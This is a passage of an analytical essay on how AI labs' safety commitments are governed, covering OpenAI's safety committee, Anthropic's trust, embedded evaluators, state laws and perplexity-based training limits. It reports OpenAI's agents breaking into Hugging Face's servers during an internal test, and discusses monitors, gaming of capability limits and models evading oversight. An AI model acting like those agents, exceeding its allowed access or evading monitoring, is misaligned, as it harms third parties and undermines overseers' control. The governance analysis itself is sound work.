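| Size of shock | Appointee who cares only about inflation | Appointee who shares society's view | Best appointee | Best appointee's weight on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 or −2 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.31 |
| +4 or −4 | 10 | 8 | 6.9 | 0.53 |

The best appointee does better than either a fixed rule or ordinary discretion, and she should be less strict when surprises are larger.

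For a lab, this means choosing someone who gives the company's lead over competitors less weight than the public would, but still some weight. A director who would halt every doubtful model has the same effect as a rule that requires a halt, including halts for false alarms. Executives who own shares probably give the lead more weight than the public does, so even a decision-maker with ordinary views would be an improvement.

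The economist Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that delegation only moves the problem, because a government tempted to inflate will also be tempted to overrule its strict central banker once people rely on her. Her protection against being overruled or dismissed therefore matters as much as her views.

### What independent central banks achieved

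*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, or with how much they varied.

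This is better than Rogoff's model predicts, because in the model a stricter central banker makes output less stable. One possible explanation is that an independent bank also prevents the economic surges politicians like to create before elections.

But data from sixteen countries can't show that independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen (1995) argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* that where the financial industry strongly opposes inflation, it secures both an independent central bank and the policies that keep prices stable. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might likewise have insisted on low inflation regardless of their central bank's legal status. Campillo and Miron (1997) found in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?* that independence explained little once they allowed for other differences, such as openness to trade and political stability.

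*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992), a wider comparison, found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was more closely related to how often central bank governors lost their jobs. Argentina's governors had a legal term of four years but lasted about one year on average, and by custom they offered to resign when the government changed. The direction of cause is uncertain here too, because high inflation may get a governor dismissed. But the comparison is a good reason to look at what happens to the people who hold a power as well as at the document that grants it.

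### What OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust can block

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the stronger formal power. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about the committee before they let the company restructure in October 2025. Under Delaware's published terms, the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee is part of the nonprofit board, which also appoints and can remove the company's directors.

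Power over releases would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, because the attack happened during a test. Not For Private Gain argues that the commitments also cover how OpenAI tests and supervises unreleased models, and how quickly it resumes training after an incident. If the group is right, the committee could have intervened before the attack, but the public doesn't know whether it tried.

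The committee has less control over the rules themselves. When OpenAI makes a material change to its Frontier Governance Framework, it presents the change to the committee "for oversight", but the framework does not require the committee's consent. OpenAI's legal department runs the process.

The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is to elect directors. If the trustees disliked a decision about a model, they would normally have to persuade the board, or elect different directors and wait for them to overrule the chief executive. That could take months. The exception is the trust's veto over Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparison with rivals, which Williams and Freund describe as extra oversight for special cases. Even then, a veto mainly stops the company from using that argument, rather than from going ahead with the model.

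Anthropic's shareholders can also limit the trust. The company said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of them could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

| Question | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Can it stop a release? | Yes | Only by refusing a Risk Report that relies on comparison with rivals |
| Can it choose the company's directors? | The nonprofit board it belongs to can | It elects some, and Anthropic planned for a majority |
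| Must it agree to changes in the rules? | No | No, though Anthropic consults it |
| Who chooses its members? | The nonprofit's board, most of whom also sit on the company's board | The existing trustees |

By Rogoff's standard, OpenAI's committee has enough power but its members are too close to the company, while Anthropic's trustees are more independent but can block very little. OpenAI could appoint more directors who, like Zico Kolter, serve only the nonprofit. Anthropic could require the trust's consent before the company weakens a rule.

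### When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. The board had the legal right to dismiss him. It had six members, including Altman, and four voted to remove him. Three of the four were outside directors who held no shares in the company.

Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. Investors pressed for his return. They had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, so many signers stood to lose money if the company collapsed. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors,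 also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Altman returned within five days, and three of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The new members included Lawrence Summers, co-author of the study of central bank independence.

The board could dismiss an executive, but it couldn't make engineers work for his successor or make Microsoft keep supporting what remained of the company. It also weakened its position by giving almost no reasons for its decision. Employees had no way to judge whether the directors were right, and they stood to lose a good deal of money by deferring to them.

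The crisis is weaker evidence about a veto over a particular model. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about the safety of the company's products. Delaying a release is also a much smaller step than removing a founder. Employees who would not accept the loss of their chief executive might accept a two-month delay, particularly if the committee could show them the test results behind it.

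### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised embedded evaluators with employee-like access. On 29 September, executives of six companies signed the White House accord, which included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

The central issue in the negotiations was who would control publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, on 5 October, both labs were still seeking strict editorial control. One of them said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

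Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto the evaluators' findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic staff may share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague.

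Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. It is developing three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier.

The new terms improve on what METR had before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. Redactions can still remove a lot. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other developers speed up, according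 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that this assessment was separate from the embedded programme, whose redactions may be lighter.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

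Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most capable ones.

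Assessors also have trouble learning things by accident, one of the main advantages of working in a company's offices. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report something discreetly would probably stay away. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such programmes and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

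By the beginning of December, Anthropic had roughly kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had started something useful that fell well short of what Altman had promised. No evaluator at either company can stop a training run or a release. They can publish and complain, and at OpenAI, Transluce can also take complaints directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its unredacted findings. This may be the most valuable of OpenAI's terms, because the committee can stop a release but has few known staff of its own to advise it on when to do so.

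The labs mostly do not pay for this work. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, devices and workspace. METR relies on donations, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. Anthropic says its evaluators should have no stake in the company and no financial dependence on it. Goodfire is the least clear case. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi compares its role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined.

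### What outsiders lose in knowledge and speed

An executive who has worked on a model for a year knows things about it that an outside investigator won't learn in six weeks. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that it delegated much of its analysis to AI agents. The investigators wrote that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

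The earlier example of a lab choosing whether to halt gives a rough idea of how much an outsider needs to know. Executives under a minimum standard had an expected loss of 14.4. An impartial outsider who could not tell a false alarm from a real danger would do best to continue with safeguards every time, with an expected loss of 17.4. If she always learned the truth, she could choose the best response to each case and reduce the expected loss to 9. She would therefore do better than the executives if she learned the truth more than about 36% of the time.

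So the objection that outsiders know too little to decide is strong when they see only what a lab shows them, but much weaker when they have real access. The example also suggests that a lab unwilling to grant that access would do better to adopt a minimum standard than to set up an ill-informed committee.

Delay can cancel the advantage of impartiality. In the same example, a perfectly informed outsider would do worse than executives under the minimum standard if waiting for her answer added more than 5.4 to the expected loss. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to respond to an alarm about a model breaking out, and no committee of part-time directors could meet in that time.

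A lab can avoid most of this problem by letting its own staff stop work at once and requiring outside consent only to resume, since a decision to resume can usually wait a few days. But executives may then hesitate to stop, much as they hesitated to declare a threshold crossed when doing so meant an indefinite halt. Giving the outsiders a deadline to answer would make executives less reluctant to stop.

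### How a lab can capture its evaluators

A lab can influence its evaluators because it chooses whom to invite and whether to invite them back. Transluce hopes to begin a broader assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, but the two have not settled the terms, so Transluce may be negotiating access for that assessment while writing its first report. Nothing suggests that this will affect its findings, but a less scrupulous evaluator in that position would have a reason to soften its report.

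Some precautions against leaks could make evaluators more dependent on the labs they evaluate. Reuters reported that the labs had discussed barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but an evaluator who can work for only one lab has more to lose from offending it. Letting a third party assign the evaluators would reduce that risk.

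Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The comparison is less reassuring than the company may have intended, because Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors failed to act in time even though they had legal powers that METR lacks. Governments could give evaluators similar backing through a regulator that can block training.

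### Signs that a check is only nominal

If a body has never refused anything, it may be powerless, or executives may avoid proposing what they know it would reject. Its record is easier to interpret if it lists the decisions it changed, with dates. Kolter's testimony about two requested delays is a start, but it doesn't show how long the delays lasted or what risk they addressed.

What happens to people who cause trouble is often a better guide to their independence than their legal protection, as it was for central bank governors in Argentina. In October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the true reason, colleagues who deal with the next evaluators will remember that he was fired. If Anthropic stopped working with METR shortly after a damaging report, outsiders should doubt METR's independence.

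It is also a bad sign when a check leaves out the most important question. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments examines whether the company follows its own safety commitments, so the assessors could all do excellent work and still not discover that OpenAI had broken one. Apollo is not allowed to publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and frequent refusals would themselves be a warning.

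A board can test its power to refuse a release before it needs to use it, by working out what would have to happen the next day. Someone would have to cut off access to the model, sales staff would have to tell customers, and the companies that supply computing power would have to keep supplying it. OpenAI's directors seem to have had no plan of this kind in November 2023. The people whose cooperation a committee would need are unlikely to side with it against a popular chief executive if they have never heard that it can stop a release.

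## What makes a lab's commitment hold

A committee that can block a release has little to enforce if the company can rewrite the rule first. A commitment holds when leaders would lose more than they gain by breaking or rewriting it. They might lose the trust of people they depend on, face a court penalty, or see rivals abandon a bargain with them.

### Reputation among staff, customers and investors

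Reputation is the weakest of these forces, though it can matter a good deal at times. OpenAI's employees reversed the board's removal of the chief executive in November 2023 by threatening to leave, but nobody has shown that staff would do the same over a broken safety rule.

Amodei argues that recruits reward safe companies, but thezvi worries that rivals will get a false impression of how much recruits care about a given practice. Candidates want to fit in at Anthropic, so they may praise a practice they hardly care about. A rival that adopted the practice to attract recruits would then lose few people by dropping it.

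It is harder to tell how investors would react to a delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its six-week delay of a training run made headlines, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, and a rise after a six-week delay is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a six-month one.

All these people can punish only what they notice. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date, so nobody could check the delay. But the company had also mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A stock market listing doesn't oblige a company to keep its safety promises, but it gives reputation some legal support by making it expensive to lie to investors about them.

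Reputation works better when someone has said in advance what would count as a breach. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong safety legislation whatever its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote. Quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he suggested testing this by writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it in public.

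### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is slightly stronger than a lab's own policy. A company can amend its own policy, but a signatory that dislikes the accord has to ignore it or withdraw, which would be more conspicuous. But no court can enforce the accord. Courts couldn't enforce the 2023 White House commitments either, and companies scored an average of 53% on them.

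InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company retreating from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. If five signatories keep their word but the sixth releases a model that helps people make weapons, the five have not prevented the harm.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, was the first American law to give safety frameworks legal force. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It also bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Illinois lawmakers took up frontier AI safety in SB 315.

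The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies may choose whether to sign the accompanying code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply, but those that refuse must still meet the act's requirements.

| Law | What is binding | Maximum penalty | May a lab rewrite its framework? |
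|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publishing a framework, following it, reporting incidents, making no false statements | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Yes, with similar disclosure |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but the EU's AI Office sees the framework and can demand more |

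The American fines are tiny compared with what a lab can gain. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. In the earlier estimate, a month's delay to one of OpenAI's models would have cost about $670 million in sales, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect the decision. The maximum European fine for a company with $40 billion in revenue would be $1.2 billion. Leaders who considered only money would still break the rule to avoid losing $670 million if they thought the chance of a full fine was below 56%.

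The laws have a greater effect than the fines alone, because a public finding that a company broke its own framework would also damage its reputation. SB 53 makes such a finding more likely by protecting safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which is the closest these laws come to a power to stop a release.

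American state law also depends on Congress leaving it in place. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier oversight, on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after it appeared in a longer discussion draft. According to Common Dreams, an industry draft that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted in October would have overridden certain state AI laws.

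### How OpenAI separated its legal duties from its voluntary ones

SB 53 requires a lab to follow its framework but lets the lab decide most of what the framework contains. A lab's lawyers will therefore want it to promise only what it is sure to do. When OpenAI announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, it wrote that the older Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

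The legal document is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, a much lower threshold than the framework's. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference.

OpenAI's commitment is weaker where a halt would harm the company most. Its top tier for cyber capability has almost the same definition as the Critical threshold, but reaching that tier does not trigger a halt. Work can continue if OpenAI decides the remaining risk is acceptable.

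OpenAI can change the legal document without its safety committee's consent, but it must assess the document at least once a year. If the assessment shows that the company has not followed the document, its European part requires a plan to correct this.

Similarly, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as proof that a lab will write one document for the law and another "for real". That reading is a little unfair, since a company can reasonably keep experimental promises separate from legal ones. But someone judging a lab should check which document contains the promise they care about. Legislators could reduce the problem by specifying some of what the legal document must contain, as the EU does in part.

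### Agreement among rivals

None of this answers the objection that a lab pausing alone only hands its lead to someone less careful. An agreement can answer it if every serious competitor joins and each can see that the others are complying.

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to pause or race. Each gets 10 if both pause, 4 if both race, and 0 if it pauses while the other races. If racing alone is worth 8, a lab will pause if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will too. These labs mainly need reassurance, which an inspector could provide. If racing alone is worth 12, reassurance doesn't help, because a lab would rather race even when it knows its rival has stopped. An agreement to pause then holds only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 2.

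A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, models such races with four variables: the gap between the competitors, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on these, both sides pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. In the last case, the model's laggard stops sprinting if it comes to believe that a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, but not if its supply of chips is cut. This counts against relying on export controls alone, though a simple model can't establish how much they slow a real competitor.

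A promise to slow down if everyone else does can also be too easy to make. Tech Trenches describes an earlier Anthropic pledge of this kind as one "that never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. A better agreement would name the companies that must join and take effect once they had all joined, so that a minor developer couldn't release the leading companies from their promises by refusing to join.

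Antitrust law is another obstacle because competitors may break it by agreeing to hold back their products. In his September essay, Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and thought they would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The New Indian Express reports that he wanted an antitrust waiver for labs in democratic countries.

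Verification may be harder still. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed tests underground. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, so the problem looks solvable among American labs. No one has announced comparable evaluators in Chinese labs.

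### Common limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits, meaning capability levels that several developers agree not to pass until they meet a stated safety condition. He wanted to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

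log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower score means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Developers measure the score on text they kept out of the training data. They usually do this after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before training it for particular tasks.

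The scores below come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The middle column converts them into the typical probability the model gave to the right token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What appeared at this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
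| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further major abilities |

Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because each benchmark is useful for only a few generations of models. Nobody would learn much by giving GPT-2 a modern test, and GPT-4 had nearly mastered the tests used for its predecessors. Perplexity also measures progress whether people or AI systems produced it. He thinks AI could bring a sudden series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, much as it recently did in mathematics, and he doubts safety research would keep up.

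Developers would be free to pass a limit once they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He also wants developers to agree how to test models in the 0.68 to 0.7 range before anyone uses them.

Most of the proposal's terms are still missing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. Reuters reported that he had not said how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Sam Altman backed the idea and connected it to the White House Accord, whose signatories had agreed to develop safety standards.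 For now the proposal is an invitation, so it binds OpenAI less than SB 53 does.

### Objections to perplexity as a limit

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that labs divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to 120 for each. If one lab's tokeniser (the program that divides up the text) splits the passage into 130 tokens, its model scores 0.92. If the other lab's tokeniser splits it into 180, its model scores 0.67. A limit of 0.7 would stop the second lab, while the first would still be well above the limit.

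Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would mostly fix this. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that adjustments were easy and that the company had made no specific proposal. Davidmanheim still thought a good-faith proposal shouldn't leave rivals to explain why the rule had to change to be fair to them.

Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI tested its models on its own internal code, which it is unlikely to share with competitors. A shared test would need text that every lab could use and none had trained on. Even then, a model trained on more code would score better on code without being more capable in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI's own scores may not be fully comparable with each other, since the company changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

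The most serious objection is that perplexity doesn't capture what happens after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz found little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If the labs had agreed in 2023 not to let perplexity fall more than slightly below GPT-4's, they could have built nearly everything OpenAI released up to late 2025, including its reasoning models, without coming near the limit.

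A lab could also cheat by deliberately worsening its model's score. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks this would be easy to do while hardly affecting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a lab could lower its performance on a particular set of text. Stein-Perlman would rather limit computing power or require a delay before deployment. He also warns that labs would keep discovering better methods while under a limit, so progress could jump once it ended.

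Computing power is also a flawed measure, because labs are learning to do more with the same amount. For this reason, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thought perplexity was a better measure than computing power alone. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called it a natural metric for many schemes to slow development.

Where to set a limit is also unclear. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Some text is unpredictable, so the score has a minimum, but nobody knows what it is. Near that minimum, a small improvement may represent a large gain in ability, so a gap of 0.02 could matter more than the gap of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

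Perplexity would therefore work better as one of several triggers. Developers could agree to stop as soon as a model passed any one of three limits, set on perplexity, computing power, and performance on a set of dangerous tasks measured after all training. Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" allows for the other triggers. His condition for resuming would still be harder to write, because Stein-Perlman is probably right that nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that going further is safe.

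### Amodei's proposed legislation

A statute could bind companies that refuse to join an agreement. On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for federal legislation with five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
3. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies.
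4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones.
5. The government could block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The states could add stricter rules, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

The waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and a qualified agency could extend it. If each new model had to come from its immediate predecessor, a 60-day wait would allow at most six rounds of improvement a year and a 90-day wait at most four. Either wait would then rule out a new generation every four weeks, which is one of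 OpenAI's markers for a Critical level of self-improvement.

But the wait doesn't limit the size of each improvement, and a lab could continue its research with older models during it. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Four to six large jumps a year would be faster than most of the industry's progress so far. The wait would mainly guarantee that people had some time to study each model before the lab used it to build the next one.

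The fifth element would be the strongest force on this scale, since a lab can't amend a statute and wouldn't decide for itself whether it had complied. Its strength depends on when the government may use the power, and Anthropic's position on that has varied. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Anthropic framework that would let government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. OpenAI's proposal from eight days earlier would not let the evaluator block anything. In October, Anthropic offered lawmakers a draft that allowed the government to block a release only if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

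The word "imminently" would have made the October power nearly useless for a model still in training, because that model's dangers may be a year away. The November outline is much better on this point. Bullock's suspicion is still understandable, because Anthropic's lobbyists took the weaker October text to Congress.

Others object to giving a regulator this power at all. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called the regulator the plan's single point of failure and said large labs would write the rules to keep competitors out. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think regulators would approve dangerous models, because nobody can reliably tell what a model may do later. In their view, companies would then continue as before, with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to avoid case-by-case judgement by permanently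 banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until federal rules are in place.

Westover and Sheffield's objection is the strongest of these, and it also applies to every safety framework that depends on test results. It supports putting the burden of proof on the lab, so that an inconclusive test blocks a model. A false alarm would then be expensive, and a regulator, unlike a lab, doesn't lose sales by raising one.

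Congress may not act soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but that what they will do about AI is still unclear and the states may move faster. President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. If he vetoed a bill that every Democrat supported, an override would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, assuming every member voted.

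### What a stronger commitment costs

The harder a rule is to break, the longer its mistakes last. Anthropic changed its policy eight times in less than three years, often for good reasons. If Congress had enacted the first version in 2023, the law would have focused on chatbot releases, and Congress would have had to amend it to cover internal tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already has a similar gap. It applies to models OpenAI has released, but to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they evade oversight.

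Suppose a rule is right in most situations, but leaders who are free to break it do so half the time when it is right, losing 100 each time. When the rule is wrong, free leaders ignore it and lose nothing, while bound leaders follow it and lose 60. Binding leaders is better on average if the rule is wrong less than about 45% of the time. If a mistake in the rule takes years to correct, and the loss from following a wrong rule rises from 60 to 150, binding is better only if the rule is wrong less than 25% of the time.

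Before he changed Anthropic's policy, Karnofsky argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that companies should treat early commitments like the first version of a product, and try them, find their faults and improve them. He thought mature research on AI risk could take decades, so waiting for it would mean accepting high risks, while committing to detailed rules too early could obstruct progress for no benefit. He suggested that critics pay less attention to how rigorous a framework looked and more to how often the company revised it and whether it settled the questions it had left open.

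This is good advice for thresholds and tests, but it gives a company under commercial pressure a respectable reason to revise anything. Legislators can safely make some duties hard to change because they depend very little on forecasts. Whatever its models can do, a lab should report serious incidents, tell the truth about its safeguards and give inspectors access. A perplexity limit of 0.7 could be badly wrong within a year, so the statute should let an agency set the number, provided the agency can revise it within weeks and does not profit from a looser one.

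## What rules required and what leaders chose in the capability jump of 2026

From July to December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped training, held back models or put off starting new ones. Few of these decisions followed directly from a written rule, so they give some evidence of how leaders use discretion when models improve quickly. Most of the details come from the companies themselves, which wanted to look careful.

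### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, during an internal test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* required safeguards during development only for Critical models. The company had not yet designated any model as Critical, so the framework did not require a halt to research after the attack.

OpenAI's leaders ordered a pause anyway. The company stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, and staff then checked each type of work before letting it restart. Some work could resume under the new controls, while other work needed further changes. The company wrote that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

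A good rule would probably have required stopping broadly and restarting piece by piece. But leaders stopped the work only after the attack, and in late June on-call staff had used their discretion to let the evaluation continue despite an alert.

### The finding on Astra

OpenAI began slowing down before it had a result that might have triggered its framework. In the first week of August, members of its technical staff said at the Black Hat security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and told the public the next day.

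OpenAI then paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. Eleven days later, a "significant number" of jobs were still waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI wrote that it was applying the same principle as in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. But the company set out its plans for stronger biology safeguards while its models were still approaching that threshold, whereas in cybersecurity it did so only when Astra might already have crossed the threshold.

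Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said the framework had committed OpenAI to pause development once a model reached Critical. On a strict reading, that obligation never took effect, because Astra was never officially both Critical and without the safeguards it needed. Until 1 September, Astra was only a model that might be Critical. OpenAI then designated it as Critical and, in the same announcement, declared its safeguards good enough for release.

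OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to Astra as soon as it suspected the model was Critical, 25 days before the designation, so it would be unfair to say the company ignored its rule. But during those 25 days it worked out what safeguards a Critical model needed, and then judged that Astra had them. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI raised the safeguards to meet a standard or chose a standard that the safeguards already met.

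### The two-week pause and the delayed training run

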